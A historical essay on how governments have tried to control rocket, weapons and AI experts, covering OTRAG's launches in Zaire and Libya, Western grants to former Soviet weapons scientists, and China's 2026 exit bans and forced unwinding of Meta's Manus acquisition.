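Lutz Kayser, an engineer in his thirties, founded the company in November 1974, according to *50 Years of OTRAG, the First Private Space Company* (Schwehm, 2024). He had studied under Eugen Sänger and worked with Wolfgang Pilz, both of whom had built rockets for Egypt. Wernher von Braun advised him, and Kurt Debus, a former director of NASA's Kennedy Space Center, chaired the board.

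The West German government had paid for much of the early research. From 1971 to 1974 it gave Kayser's previous company several million dollars, and in 1972 the state test site at Lampoldshausen ran his engines at half power, as DLR's *Engine test for the OTRAG rocket* records. When the government lost interest, Kayser kept the rights and turned to private investors. About 600 had invested $26 million by 1978, according to Reason's *African Deception* (1978), a libertarian magazine article that strongly supported the company.

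Tax deductions may have made this investment almost free. MSZ, a Marxist magazine that thought the company was a sham, wrote in 1981 that investors could claim losses equal to 200 percent of what they had paid in. Somebody who invested 100,000 marks and paid tax at 50 percent would then save 100,000 marks in tax. If this is right, West German taxpayers were covering much of the cost of a project their government had stopped funding.

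Kayser's basic module was a pair of steel tanks made from ordinary pipeline tubes a foot wide. One tank held diesel oil and the other nitric acid, which fed simple engines. OTRAG filled the tanks about two thirds full and let compressed air push the liquids out, so the rocket did not need the expensive pumps that most large rockets use. Volkswagen windshield wiper motors worked the valves, and a computer steered the rocket by reducing the thrust on one side. For a heavier satellite, OTRAG would bundle more modules together.

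The fuel was weak, and the finished rocket would have weighed about twice as much as a conventional one. But OTRAG expected to build each rocket for $4 million to $5 million and charge no more than $15 million per launch. Reason put a launch of Ariane, the rocket that European governments were developing, at $40 million.

OTRAG could test engines and assemble modules in West Germany, but the country was too crowded for launching large rockets, which drop their empty stages far from the launch site. A rocket launched near the equator also gets more help from the Earth's rotation. The project was politically awkward too, because a satellite launcher looks a lot like the long-range missiles that West Germany had agreed not to build. Still, no West German law forbade Kayser's work, so the move was not sheltering at first.

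### The agreement with Mobutu

The Week's *How a German firm and African dictator tried to launch satellites* (2020) traces the choice of Zaire (now the Democratic Republic of the Congo) to a chance meeting. A German businessman who had helped organize the 1974 boxing match between Muhammad Ali and George Foreman in Kinshasa suggested Zaire as a launch site. President Mobutu Sese Seko admired German technology and liked the idea of running the first African country to launch a rocket into space. His government signed a contract with OTRAG in December 1975.

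The contract leased OTRAG 100,000 square kilometers in the southeastern region of Shaba, an area nearly as large as East Germany. Most accounts say the lease ran for 24 years, although Lugha Yangu's *When Zaire Almost Won the Space Race* gives 50. There OTRAG could take any measures it considered necessary for "full and complete power." It alone could discipline its staff and their families, who were exempt from Zairean law. Zaire agreed to remove any residents OTRAG did not want there and to close the airspace to everyone else.

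Zaire was to get 5 percent of what OTRAG's customers paid for launches, starting in 1980. OTRAG hoped to launch ten rockets a year for about $12 million each, which would have brought Zaire $6 million a year. The contract also promised Zaire a free launch of a reconnaissance satellite and a 20 percent discount on later launches. Kayser said that Mobutu wanted to "see every mouse on both sides of his frontier." *Penthouse News Release on German Missile Range in Zaire*, a press release in the CIA's files, gave a rent of $50 million a year, but Reason's figure of 5 percent is more believable because it follows the wording of the contract. Under those terms, Mobutu would receive almost nothing until OTRAG had a working rocket and paying customers.

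### Three launches

OTRAG launched its first rocket in Zaire on May 17, 1977. It had only two modules and stood 33 feet tall. The crew lifted the nose cone into place with a hoist made of logs. The rocket reached about 20 kilometers according to Reason, or 12 according to muellerfreitag's *The German Elon of the 70s*. A second launch succeeded on May 20, 1978. The third failed on June 5 as Mobutu watched.

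OTRAG had planned to test bigger bundles each year and, by 1981, to have a rocket that could put ten tons into low orbit. It had started this work but had not yet done the hard part, which was getting dozens of engines to work together.

### Accusations from the East and from New York

In August 1977 the Paris magazine *Afrique-Asie* published the contract and alleged that OTRAG was testing military missiles. Its editor said that rebels who had invaded Shaba from Angola that year had found the contract. According to the London *Observer*, someone had stolen it from a safe in Zaire's embassy in Bonn, and West German officials blamed East German intelligence.

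*Pravda* soon repeated the accusation. In December the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, condemned the "missile testing center in Zaire" while welcoming Angola's president to Moscow. Angola had some reason to worry even if the rockets were civilian, because Mobutu wanted to use his free satellite to watch his neighbors.

When rebels attacked Shaba again in May 1978, the *Observer* reported that East Germany was directing them, apparently to stop the rocket tests. NZPA-Reuter's *Attack ‘aims to end rocket tests’* noted that the report gave no sources. The *Observer*'s account also fits poorly with the first invasion, which came before OTRAG had launched anything.

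In March 1978, the reporter Tad Szulc made the most detailed accusation in the American magazine *Penthouse*. He wrote that OTRAG was a front through which West Germany was testing cruise missiles and intermediate-range ballistic missiles, and that the CIA had helped by recruiting scientists. *West German Rocket Firm OTRAG*, a CIA memorandum dated May 2, 1978, makes the CIA's involvement unlikely. In the memorandum, the agency's director gave Secretary of State Cyrus Vance, at Vance's request, a "best assessment" of what OTRAG was doing. He included an "alleged copy" of the contract, which he noted had appeared in a Paris magazine. If the CIA had been coordinating the project, it would probably have had a better copy.

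### Whether the rockets in Zaire were weapons

The main evidence for a military purpose was the contract, which seemed far too generous for an ordinary business deal, and the fact that a rocket able to launch a heavy satellite can also carry a warhead a long way. Szulc's other evidence was weak. He named no sources, and one item was a photograph of a cruise missile over what "appeared to be African terrain."

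The physical evidence contradicts the Soviet claims. A rocket that climbs 20 kilometers straight up can travel only about 40 kilometers when fired at an angle. Bhupendra Jasani, a satellite expert in Stockholm, worked out that two Soviet reconnaissance satellites had passed over the site in good conditions in July 1977 and would have shown a simple runway and nothing like a military rocket. The Soviet Union never published a picture to support its claims.

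In November 1978 a British minister, Lord Goronwy-Roberts, told the House of Lords that the Western European Union, the alliance that supervised West Germany's arms limits, had looked into the allegations and found no basis for them. Several of his listeners were more upset about the territory than the rockets, and one asked how a private company could set up "virtually an independent State within an African State" (Hansard, 1978).

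Reason's technical defense is weaker. It argued that nobody would want a missile burning diesel oil and nitric acid, because the crew would have to fuel it just before launch, in view of satellites. But the Soviet Scud, one of the most widely used missiles, burned a kerosene-based fuel with nitric acid. The rockets that flew in Zaire were almost certainly not weapons, but a government that wanted a missile could have learned a lot from the people who built them.

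### Why Mobutu canceled the contract

By 1978 several governments wanted OTRAG stopped, for different reasons. France was a leading partner in the Ariane rocket, which OTRAG hoped to undercut, and had long opposed German work on large rockets. Reason magazine suspected that American officials did not want other countries to have their own spy satellites. *Geopolitics and Technological Containment of Private Spaceflight* (2025) names the United States, the Soviet Union and West Germany itself as the main opponents, and attributes their resistance to fear that the technology would reach hostile states.

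Bonn told its allies that it had nothing to do with OTRAG. But the company gave the Soviet Union an excuse to talk about German militarism, and it competed with a European rocket that Bonn was helping to fund. Unlike the engineers in Egypt, OTRAG brought West Germany no obvious diplomatic benefit to offset the embarrassment.

Mobutu canceled the lease in the spring of 1979. He had ignored Soviet complaints for more than a year, so they alone cannot explain his decision. He depended much more on the West. French troops had come to his rescue in Shaba in May 1978, which in Lugha Yangu's view gave France the power to insist. West Germany had leverage too. That year its defense ministry began sending Zaire radios and vehicles as part of a European aid effort, according to the Bundestag's *Militärische Zusammenarbeit mit Zaire* (1985), a government reply to questions in parliament. Some accounts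 say Chancellor Helmut Schmidt also promised Mobutu 100 million marks in development aid for ending the lease. No public document confirms this, but it would have been a good deal for Mobutu. He had seen a rocket fail and had not yet received any rent, and even OTRAG's most optimistic payments would have taken almost nine years to add up to that amount.

The *Penthouse* press release had called the contract "non-cancellable." Kayser reportedly learned from journalists that it was over.

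### Libya, a host that Bonn could not pressure

OTRAG left Zaire and ended production in Germany, according to b14643.eu, an account favorable to the company. The Libyan leader, Muammar Gaddafi, then offered it a site in the Sahara, about 600 kilometers south of Tripoli. OTRAG first launched from there in March 1981. Kayser later reported about 14 launches in Libya, but outsiders have not confirmed the number.

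The suspicion that OTRAG was helping to build weapons was much more plausible in Libya. Gaddafi had bought about 80 Scuds from the Soviet Union in 1976 and then failed to get longer-range missiles from Moscow or Brazil. NTI's *Libya Missile Overview* states that OTRAG agreed in 1980 to develop a missile infrastructure for Libya. The Wisconsin Project's *Libya Chemical Milestones* says that its engineers had already begun work on a medium-range missile in 1979. In the fall of 1981, American and European intelligence reports found that Libyan military officials were running much of the operation. OTRAG denied that it was trying to sell military equipment to Libya, Pakistan, Iraq and other countries, but it halted its work in Libya, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *German rocketmaker halts operations in Libya*.

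NTI attributes the halt to pressure from the West German government. Bonn probably pressed the company because it had little power over Libya. Szatkowski (2013), in *Gaddafis Libyen und die Bundesrepublik Deutschland 1969 bis 1982*, uses foreign ministry files to show how much West Germany had at stake. In 1981 Libya supplied 15 percent of West Germany's imported oil, and by the end of the year Bonn had guaranteed nearly 13 billion marks in exports and credits to Libya. About 4,800 West Germans lived there, and Gaddafi had already jailed some to put pressure on Bonn.

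That November the foreign ministry opposed ending guarantees even for projects of the Libyan armed forces, arguing that the line between civilian and military was blurred under Gaddafi anyway. That blurring is also a good reason to doubt that a rocket company in the Libyan desert could have stayed civilian.

OTRAG's last launch took place in September 1983, at a range in northern Sweden. None of its rockets ever reached orbit.

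### What Bonn could reach

Bonn could influence OTRAG's funding because the investors paid their taxes in West Germany. If the 200 percent deduction existed, ending it would have removed much of their reason to invest. Bonn does not seem to have ended it while OTRAG was in Zaire, since MSZ still described it as current in 1981.

Bonn could also stop shipments. OTRAG built its modules in Stuttgart, and its own cargo airline flew the parts from Munich to Shaba, as Kayser's nephew recalls in an obituary (Kayser (2017), in *R.I.P. Lutz Kayser*). Until 1978 a company needed an export permit only for rockets suited to military use. On May 3, 1978, the day after the CIA director's memorandum, the government extended the requirement to all rockets larger than fireworks and toys, even those fit only for tests. Its explanation, in the Bundestag's *Aufhebbare Sechsunddreißigste Verordnung zur Änderung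 der Ausfuhrliste* (1978), mentions that private companies had recently begun developing rockets, but does not name OTRAG. Bonn could now refuse a permit because an export would harm its foreign relations, without having to show that the rocket was a weapon. This power brought OTRAG's work abroad much closer to sheltering.

The new rule covered only parts designed specially for rockets. That included OTRAG's engines, but probably not steel pipes or wiper motors that anyone could buy. Kayser had chosen the pipes and motors to save money, and they would also have made his rocket easier to copy in a country under an embargo.

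In April 1987 seven Western governments, including those of the United States, France and West Germany, agreed on common export guidelines for rockets that could carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometers. The guidelines, which were not a treaty, were based on a rocket's payload and range, so calling it a satellite launcher would no longer have helped an exporter much.

None of this stopped German engineers from working on rockets abroad. In 1989 prosecutors in Munich were investigating a Libyan rocket project called Ittisalt, according to the Bundestag's *Höhenforschungs-Raketen und Träger-Technologie-Regime* (1989). Bonn first required Germans to get a permit before helping with a foreign rocket that could carry weapons in the summer of 1990. The requirement applied even if they lived abroad and contributed only knowledge. The government said in the Bundestag's *Aufhebbare Achte Verordnung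 zur Änderung der Außenwirtschaftsverordnung* (1990) that German technicians in Egypt, Argentina and Iraq had seriously damaged its foreign relations. The rule exempted work in allied countries and for the European Space Agency. If it had existed in 1979, it might have kept some of Kayser's engineers out of Libya, but OTRAG was already vulnerable without it because the company still needed German investors and parts.

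## Paying former Soviet weapons scientists to stay, from 1991

West Germany's permit rule of 1990 threatened to punish engineers who helped with foreign rockets. About eighteen months later the Soviet Union broke up, and far more weapons specialists were at risk of working for foreign programs. The Soviet government had kept them in closed institutes and rarely let them travel. Russia, the home state of most of them, could no longer be sure of keeping them, and it went months at a time without paying them. The United States, Japan and the European Union responded by paying them to stay. These third states were practicing a kind of denial without recruiting anyone.

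### How many people, and how little they earned

In January 1992 Robert Gates, the director of the CIA, told a Senate committee that 1,000 to 2,000 former Soviet nuclear scientists might emigrate or sell what they knew. He said this worried the United States more than the loss of weapons or materials. *The Missing Link?* (Zinberg 1995), a paper for the United Nations, gives other estimates of 2,000 to 6,000, and much higher ones if the engineers who assembled weapons are included. Under an agreement with the United States, the authorities were tracking only several hundred. A scientist at Los Alamos told Zinberg that out of a million scientists and engineers, a certain fraction would have to prove "non-patriotic."

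Pay had collapsed for former Soviet scientists, including those at the weapons centers. Ganguli's *Saving Soviet Science* (2011) puts the average Russian wage in 1993 at about $26 a month, and scientists she interviewed in other former Soviet republics remembered earning as little as $7. By the mid-1990s, the usual estimate for a mid-level researcher was $100, according to the US National Academies. In June 1995 the chairman of a Russian parliamentary subcommittee wrote that nuclear specialists were "driven to desperation," in a letter that appears in the National Security Archive's *3429 Soviet Nuclear Warheads Outside Russia at End of USSR in 1991*.

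It is much harder to say who was trying to hire them. The Monterey Institute, an American research center, collected press reports on the subject and warned that they were unsubstantiated. In one, a Japanese weekly alleged that some 160 Russian nuclear and missile specialists had gone to work in North Korean laboratories. The Wisconsin Project's *Russia Transfer of Missiles, Missile Technology and Submarines Reported by the Press* lists a report that China recruited as many as a thousand weapons specialists in 1993. The scientific director of Arzamas-16, a major nuclear weapons center, said Iraq had offered $2 billion for a warhead. He made the claim just after his staff had protested over two months of unpaid wages, and nobody ever confirmed it.

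Some specialists approached foreign governments themselves. Igor Domaradskij, the former director of a biological weapons institute at Obolensk, wrote in his memoir that he offered his services to the Chinese embassy in Moscow in March 1992 because he was desperate for work. *Bioweapons from Russia*, in Issues in Science and Technology, retells the story.

Skeptics thought the danger was exaggerated. An anonymous American reviewer, whom Zinberg quotes, called the warnings "self-serving misinformation" from scientists and their Western friends who wanted large subsidies. The weapons institutes did stand to gain from Western alarm. A Russian ministry estimated that 90,000 scientists left in 1991, about 95 percent of them for Israel, Germany or the United States. But as Zinberg notes, if 100,000 leave and five of them go to work for Iran or Libya, the total is a poor measure of the danger.

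### The missile engineers at the Moscow airport

In February 1992 a Russian named Anatoliy Rubtsov began recruiting in Miass, a town in the Urals and the home of the Makeyev Design Bureau, which was responsible for submarine-launched missiles and the Scud. He posed as a government official but was working for North Korea, according to CNS's *Chronology of North Korea's Missile Trade and Developments*. He offered $1,500 to $4,000 a month. In August ten of his recruits traveled to North Korea to check that the jobs were real.

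On October 15 Russian police stopped 32 of the engineers at Moscow's Sheremetyevo airport. They stopped a second group on November 5, which brought the total to 64. The authorities kept the October group at a rest house near Moscow for two months and then let them go back to Miass. Police also reportedly turned back several dozen nuclear physicists bound for North Korea, but reports differ on the dates and places.

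Russian Deputy Foreign Minister Georgy Kunadze then threatened to suspend diplomatic relations with North Korea, which promised in January 1993 not to employ Russian missile or nuclear specialists. North Korea may have broken that promise within the year. According to one report in the Monterey collection, Russia expelled a senior North Korean delegate that December for recruiting nuclear scientists.

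Accounts disagree on when the arrests happened. The Office of Technology Assessment (1994), in *Proliferation and the Former Soviet Union*, dates them to December 1992 and counts more than 50 people. A *Washington Post* story, reprinted as IOL's *Russian documents show designs similar to North Korean missiles*, dates them to the summer of 1993. The later date must be wrong, because a Russian news agency reported in February 1993 that the engineers were already back in Miass.

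The Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, also suspected that the arrests were a "sting." All the engineers had the necessary visas, and the police caught them as they were about to leave. The police may well have let the scheme run for a while, but Kunadze would hardly have threatened to break off relations over a plot his own government had invented.

American, Russian and South Korean intelligence officials later concluded that some of the scientists eventually reached North Korea despite the arrests, according to IOL. In June 2016 North Korea successfully tested the Hwasong-10, a missile that appears to use the same engine as the R-27, an old Makeyev design, and to share many of its features. This fits the officials' conclusion, but drawings or spare engines could also explain the resemblance. If Makeyev engineers did work on the missile in the 1990s, North Korea still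 waited about twenty years for a successful flight.

### Vyacheslav Danilenko in Iran

In November 2011 the International Atomic Energy Agency reported strong indications that a foreign expert had helped Iran develop a way of setting off a nuclear weapon. In an implosion bomb, the explosives around the core must detonate at many points almost simultaneously to compress it evenly.

News reports identified the expert as Vyacheslav Danilenko, a Ukrainian. He spent about three decades at Chelyabinsk-70, a Soviet nuclear weapons center, and left in 1989, according to The Diplomat's *Spotting Nuclear Weapons Scientists* (2011). His contacts with Iran began in 1995. Albright, Brannan and colleagues write in *Russian Scientist Helped Nuclear Program?* that he worked in Iran from 1996 to 2002.

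The evidence against Danilenko was partly technical. The IAEA had obtained material from a member state about an Iranian system for detonating a half-sphere of explosives from many points. According to the Institute for Science and International Security (2011), an American research group, the material described a technique for monitoring the explosion that closely resembled one in a paper by Danilenko. The institute thought Iran was unlikely to have designed such a small, sophisticated system alone.

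Danilenko denied the allegations. He told RFE/RL, an American-funded broadcaster, that he understood "absolutely nothing in nuclear physics" and was hopeless with computers. The news agency IPS argued that he had worked only on nanodiamonds, tiny diamonds formed in explosions and used in industrial polishes and lubricants. The IAEA had also linked the foreign expert to a large steel chamber for explosive tests at Parchin, a military site. Global Issues' *Ex-Inspector Rejects IAEA Iran Bomb Test Chamber Claim* (2011) reports that a former IAEA inspector rejected the claim that Iran had built such a chamber for nuclear tests. Danilenko said he had not helped build one.

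The nanodiamond defense is weaker than it looks. Gorwitz's *Vyacheslav Danilenko* uses open publications to show that Danilenko had developed explosions that converge inward, and instruments to measure them, at Chelyabinsk-70. Gorwitz also helped write the institute's original accusation, so he was not neutral, but published papers are easy to check. Danilenko's ignorance of nuclear physics is irrelevant, because detonating a half-sphere evenly is a problem in explosives. However, Iranian engineers could have copied the monitoring technique from his paper without his help. Danilenko probably gave Iran knowledge useful for a weapon, but it is much less clear that he knew what it was for, and he could have taught much of it while honestly making diamonds.

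A grant program for the weapons center's current staff could also have missed Danilenko, who had left two years before the Soviet Union collapsed.

Few other cases have come to light. *Swords into Market Shares* (Schweitzer, 2000) found that few Russian weapons specialists had sold their secrets, while tens of thousands had left their laboratories to become traders and handymen. A Pentagon adviser counted about 300 former biological weapons scientists who had emigrated to the United States, Europe and elsewhere, but nobody knew how many had gone to countries that might want such weapons.

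### The International Science and Technology Center

The International Science and Technology Center in Moscow was the largest of the programs that tried to keep these scientists at home. The United States, Japan, Russia and the European Community agreed to set it up in 1992. Russia's parliament did not ratify the agreement, so the center started work provisionally in March 1994. The first outside pledges came to more than $75 million, and Russia contributed a rent-free building with utilities and security.

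The center paid for civilian research projects by people who had worked on nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, missiles or advanced conventional arms. *ISTC Fact Sheet*, a notice from 1992 with a State Department address, describes the procedure:

1. A scientist, institute, company or government agency submitted a proposal.
2. The center's staff and the member governments judged its scientific merit and whether it served the center's aims.
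3. The government of the country where the work would take place had to approve it.
4. The governing board made the final decision, and each member then said whether its government would pay for all or part of the project.

The third step gave Russia a veto over every project on its territory. In return, the center could pay scientists directly and free of tax. Direct payment mattered because an institute might not pass on their wages.

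In 2010 the center awarded $25.5 million to more than 11,000 scientists, or about $2,300 each, according to NTI's *International Science and Technology Center (ISTC)*. ISTC's much later *Fact Sheet* gives totals of more than $1.6 billion, 4,500 projects and 80,000 experts over almost thirty years. It counts about $1.5 billion of this money as spending in Russia up to 2015. That figure seems more likely to be the center's total spending while its headquarters was in Moscow, because almost a quarter of its projects were in other countries by 2010.

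Congress also set aside $35 million in 1994 for partnerships between American companies, American laboratories and former Soviet institutes. The financier George Soros created a private foundation, the International Science Foundation, which reportedly spent more than $250 million on former Soviet science.

Some Russian officials distrusted these programs. In January 1995 a leaked document from the Federal Counterintelligence Service, a successor to the KGB, accused Soros's foundation of helping Americans steal Russian discoveries. The science minister and many leading scientists denounced the accusation. Parliament held hearings but took no further action.

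Russia nevertheless left the center. President Dmitry Medvedev confirmed the decision by decree in August 2010, and the center closed its Moscow office in July 2015 and moved to Kazakhstan. Russia had come to regard the program as obsolete after a decade of economic growth, according to The Moscow Times (2011). WMD Junction's *The Dying Voice of Cooperative Nonproliferation's Greatest Advocates* also attributes the withdrawal to Russian scientists' loss of the political influence needed to defend the program.

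The Russian government later accused the center of taking part in a biological weapons program. The center replied that Russia itself had approved the projects. The center has an interest in saying so, but the 1992 rules support its claim.

### What Russian scientists said they would do

For about ten years nobody had good evidence on whether such programs worked. Deborah Ball, an analyst at the Livermore weapons laboratory, and the sociologist Theodore Gerber tried to find out with a survey in 2002 and 2003. They reported the results in *Russian Scientists and Rogue States* (2005), and Ball described the survey's design in a Wilson Center lecture, *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue?*

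A survey of 602 physicists, chemists and biologists at twenty Russian institutes found that half had received Western grants, 12 percent had applied and been refused, and 38 percent had never applied. Twenty-one percent said they would consider moving to work in Iran, Iraq, Syria or North Korea. Older scientists, women and people in the Moscow area were less likely to say so. Scientists who had done weapons research were as likely as the rest.

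Of the scientists with Western grants, 12 percent would consider such a move, compared with 25 percent of those without. Ball concluded that "the programs work." (Two equal groups at 12 and 25 percent would average 18.5 percent rather than 21, so some of these figures may reflect a statistical adjustment or missing answers.)

The main weakness is that the grants were not awarded at random. Western reviewers chose scientists with good records and probably with contacts abroad, who had better prospects in Russia or the West and less reason to consider working for North Korea. Scientists who had applied and been refused would make a fairer comparison, but they made up only 12 percent of the sample, or about 70 people. The grantees also had a reason to give reassuring answers, because the State Department had funded the survey to evaluate its own programs.

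The survey also left out some of the people Gates had worried about most, because Russia's atomic energy ministry refused Ball and Gerber access to its institutes, including the nuclear weapons centers. A Carnegie Endowment survey did cover Russia's closed nuclear cities. At a U.S. Senate hearing in the early 2000s, a senator cited its findings that 58 percent of the specialists had to take second jobs and that 14 percent wanted to work abroad. The 14 percent includes those who hoped to work in the United States.

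### What a $500 grant did

Ina Ganguli, an economist, avoided the selection problem by studying grants awarded under a simple rule. In 1993 Soros's foundation gave more than 26,000 scientists in the former Soviet Union $500 each, about a year's salary. To pay them quickly, it funded every applicant who had published at least three papers in approved journals since 1988 and met a few other conditions, such as having a low income.

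The eligibility rule created pairs of scientists who were almost identical except for the grant. A physicist with two papers from 1992 and one from 1988 qualified, but a colleague with two from 1992 and one from 1987 did not. If those who qualified then did better than those who just missed out, across hundreds of such scientists, the grant is the likely cause.

| Outcome | Scientists just below the cutoff | Estimated effect of the grant |
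| --- | --- | --- |
| Papers, 1994–1997 | 1.7 | +1.9 |
| Papers, 1998–2002 | 1.9 | +2.9 |
| Still publishing in 1998–2002 | 50% | +40 percentage points |

Ganguli roughly calculated that the foundation paid $100 for each additional paper. These effects are very large for a single payment, and their exact size is doubtful. Many scientists who qualified never applied, and some below the cutoff seem to have received the money, so qualifying raised the chance of a grant by only about 15 percentage points. Ganguli therefore had to multiply the observed differences by almost seven, which also multiplied any error. A more cautious method, which counts everyone who qualified whether or not they took the money, gives a 20 percent increase in papers per year. Some of the long-run effect may also come from later grants that the first one helped people win. The published version, Ganguli (2017), retains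 the main findings that the grants more than doubled publications for scientists near the cutoff and kept people in science.

The grant had a large effect on whether scientists outside Moscow stayed in science, but no effect in Moscow, where there were more jobs and other sources of funding. This suggests that small payments retain people mainly when they have few alternatives, which is not true of most AI researchers.

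Ganguli found no significant change in emigration overall, but among Moscow scientists who kept publishing, the grant cut emigration by 32 percentage points. The foundation also gave $1,000 to the research teams of about 2,000 top scientists. This second grant seems to have helped the team leaders emigrate, probably because it let them continue their research until they could find a job abroad.

### Whether the grants kept weapons knowledge at home

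Ganguli's evidence that money caused scientists to stay is much better than Ball and Gerber's, but she did not measure whether it kept them out of foreign weapons programs. Her sample consisted of scientists who published in open journals, and she counted them as emigrants if a later paper gave a foreign address. A scientist who joined a secret missile program in North Korea would have published nothing, so her data could not distinguish him from one who had quit physics.

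Leaving science was also not a proliferation risk in itself. Dezhina and Graham (2002) describe how many of the best scientists took positions in the United States and Europe, while thousands changed careers. This hurt Russian science, but a weapons designer who took an unrelated job did not help Iraq. A program could therefore preserve a great deal of science without preventing much proliferation.

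Ball and Gerber asked the right question, but people who say they would consider a move usually don't make it. *'Brain Drain' Threatens Nations' Scientific Heritage* (Chelyshev, 1994) reports that in 1994 a Russian state committee cited a poll in which 80 percent of scientists said they would emigrate if they could. A vice-president of the Russian Academy of Sciences said that 12 percent of researchers had gone abroad in the early 1990s. The gap between saying and going was probably wider for North Korea, since few scientists would have chosen it over Germany at similar pay.

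The engineers from Miass are the best evidence on the other side. One recruiter with a credible offer persuaded more than 60 people from a single town to prepare to leave within about nine months. Stated willingness may matter a lot once a recruiter like Rubtsov appears, even if it may have meant little before.

The small number of known departures may mean that few scientists left, or that others left undetected. The Office of Technology Assessment pointed out that failed attempts are more visible than successful ones. Danilenko's work in Iran became a public controversy only in 2011, fifteen years after it began. However, colleagues of Khan and of the German centrifuge experts learned of their help within about a year. If hundreds of Russian weapons designers had gone to work in Iran or North Korea, more of them would probably have surfaced by now. A few dozen could have escaped notice,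 which would be enough people to develop some weapons.

Even if the true number is small, the grants were not the only reason. Russian police stopped some people, others found work at home or in the West, and the Russian economy eventually recovered. The grants probably left fewer people desperate enough to accept a bad offer. Nobody has shown how many fewer, but the center cost so little that it would have been worth funding even if it stopped only a few.

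The money also helped keep Russian institutes running, including ones that had built weapons. The Office of Technology Assessment counted it as an advantage that Russia would keep its "valuable stock of human capital." The National Research Council's *An Assessment of the International Science and Technology Center* (1996) reports that the Ioffe Institute, a physics institute in St. Petersburg, got 30 percent of its income from foreign programs in 1995. By then it was spending 65 percent of its budget on salaries, up from 25 percent in 1991, and only 5 to 7 percent on research and equipment. Where the recipients were weapons specialists, the United States was helping a former enemy keep a skilled workforce together. American officials preferred this to having the same people look for work in Iran, and they were probably right.

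But an institute that survives can also sell its knowledge without its scientists leaving. In 1994 an American from Los Alamos working in Moscow said that foreign trade offices there were giving nuclear projects to Russian institutes "one piece at a time." Parrish and Robinson (2000) found that the problem had increasingly shifted from emigration to the training of foreigners at institutes in the former Soviet Union. In July 1998 the Russian government closed a course for Iranian students at a technical university in St. Petersburg on national security grounds.

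The Russian government also sent expertise abroad itself. In February 1995 it announced a sale of nuclear power reactors to Iran, where Russian technologists were already working, and planned to train 150 Iranians in nuclear engineering. Western grants gave individual scientists a reason to refuse foreign offers, but could do little to stop transfers that their own government had approved.

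## States court AI teams and restrict their departure, 2025–2026

In the 1990s Western governments tried to keep Russian weapons scientists at home by paying them. In 2026 China instead barred the two founders of an AI company from leaving the country, ordered the company's American buyer to give it up, and reportedly made leading AI staff ask permission before traveling abroad.

### Manus leaves Beijing for Singapore

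Manus is an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks such as browsing the internet and writing reports with little human help. Its developer, the startup Butterfly Effect, was founded in 2022 and had offices in Beijing and Wuhan, according to *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026). The startup launched Manus in March 2025, soon after the Chinese AI company DeepSeek shook global markets. That summer, it laid off staff in China and presented itself as a Singapore company.

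Gordon (2026), in *China’s decision to block the $2 billion Meta-Manus deal*, suggests that American rules gave Manus a reason to move. The United States largely bars its investors from Chinese AI, and the Treasury was reportedly looking into an earlier Manus funding round that included the Silicon Valley firm Benchmark. A Singapore company could also hope to buy advanced Nvidia chips that American export controls keep out of China. Other Chinese companies had tried similar moves with little success. TikTok set up an international headquarters in Singapore but still faced a ban in the United States, and the fashion company Shein has not managed to list its shares anywhere.

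China had not forbidden or restricted Manus's work when the company left, so Singapore was not sheltering it. The rocket company OTRAG was in a similar position when it moved to Zaire. But Manus needed much less from its host, since an AI agent company requires offices and rented computers rather than a launch site.

### Meta buys the company and China investigates

Meta, the American owner of Facebook, acquired the startup Manus on December 29, 2025, for about $2 billion. Meta promised to end Chinese ownership of Manus and close its remaining operations in China. It also said most Manus employees were already in Singapore.

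Chinese officials were not satisfied, and in January the commerce ministry said that companies must follow Chinese law when they invest abroad, export technology, transfer data or sell themselves to foreign buyers. According to Gordon, the authorities noted that Manus still relied on Chinese talent and technology.

In March the National Development and Reform Commission, China's main economic planning agency, summoned the Singapore-based Manus founders Xiao Hong and Ji Yichao to a meeting in Beijing. Officials questioned them about possible violations of foreign investment rules and then told them they could not leave China. Bloomberg Law's *China Restricts Manus Founders From Leaving China, FT Says* (2026) attributes this account to a *Financial Times* report that relied on three people with knowledge of the matter. Chinese authorities often bar people from leaving during an investigation,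 but they could stop these founders only because the two had returned to China.

On April 27 the commission published a one-line statement prohibiting the foreign acquisition of Manus and requiring the parties to withdraw. The Associated Press's *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus* (2026) reports that the decision came from the office that reviews foreign investment for security risks. The statement did not name Meta or give reasons. Meta replied that the deal "complied fully with applicable law."

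Observers disagreed about what China was protecting. Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, said that China regarded AI talent and capabilities as "a core national security asset." Gordon doubts that Manus was especially strategic and thinks officials may have objected more to "Singapore-washing," or moving to Singapore to shed a Chinese identity. Both explanations could be true. Manus made agents and was not a leading developer of AI models, so losing it would have hurt China less than losing DeepSeek. But if the sale had gone through, founders of more important companies could have followed the same route.

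### Meta gives Manus up

It was not obvious how anybody could reverse the purchase. Manus employees had already joined Meta's AI team, and investors including Tencent and HongShan (HSG) had been paid. Meta nevertheless complied:

- **June:** From the beginning of the month, Meta barred Manus and its staff from its internal data systems, according to The Business Times' *Meta starts unwinding Singapore-based Manus deal by splitting operations, data* (2026). It also told its own staff to phase out Manus, and the founders were looking for $1 billion for a buyback, as Stan (2026), in *Meta cuts Manus off from data systems, begins unwinding deal*, reports. About a week later, The Business Times' *Manus original investors plan to buy back AI firm from Meta* (2026) put the planned price at $2 billion and named Tencent, HSG and ZhenFund among the buyers.
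- **August:** Manus announced that it would operate independently again. It would also delete data that certain users had created since the day Meta bought it. Stanciuc (2026), in *'Independent company': Manus leaves Meta after China block*, gives August 24 as the date of the deletion. Manus said only that it had to comply with regulations "in specific parts of the world."
- **October:** Butterfly Effect completed a funding round of more than $500 million, led by Boyu Capital and IDG Capital.

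AsiaOne's *Manus raises more than $639m after Meta exit* (2026; the headline figure is in Singapore dollars) cites a report that Manus's annualized revenue had grown from $100 million at the time of the sale to about $500 million by June. The company was considering a joint venture incorporated in China, which could lead to a listing in Hong Kong in 2027 or later. If the venture goes ahead, the order will have brought at least part of the business back under Chinese law. It is unclear whether Xiao and Ji can travel again.

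China had barred the two founders from leaving, and some of the investors who would have to take the company back were Chinese. This gave China leverage even though it could not send police to Singapore or to Meta's offices in California. West Germany had similar power over OTRAG's investors but was slow to use it. There is no good way to tell whether the exit bans or the pressure on companies mattered more, but the bans came first, and the founders could hardly refuse to cooperate while they were unable to leave China.

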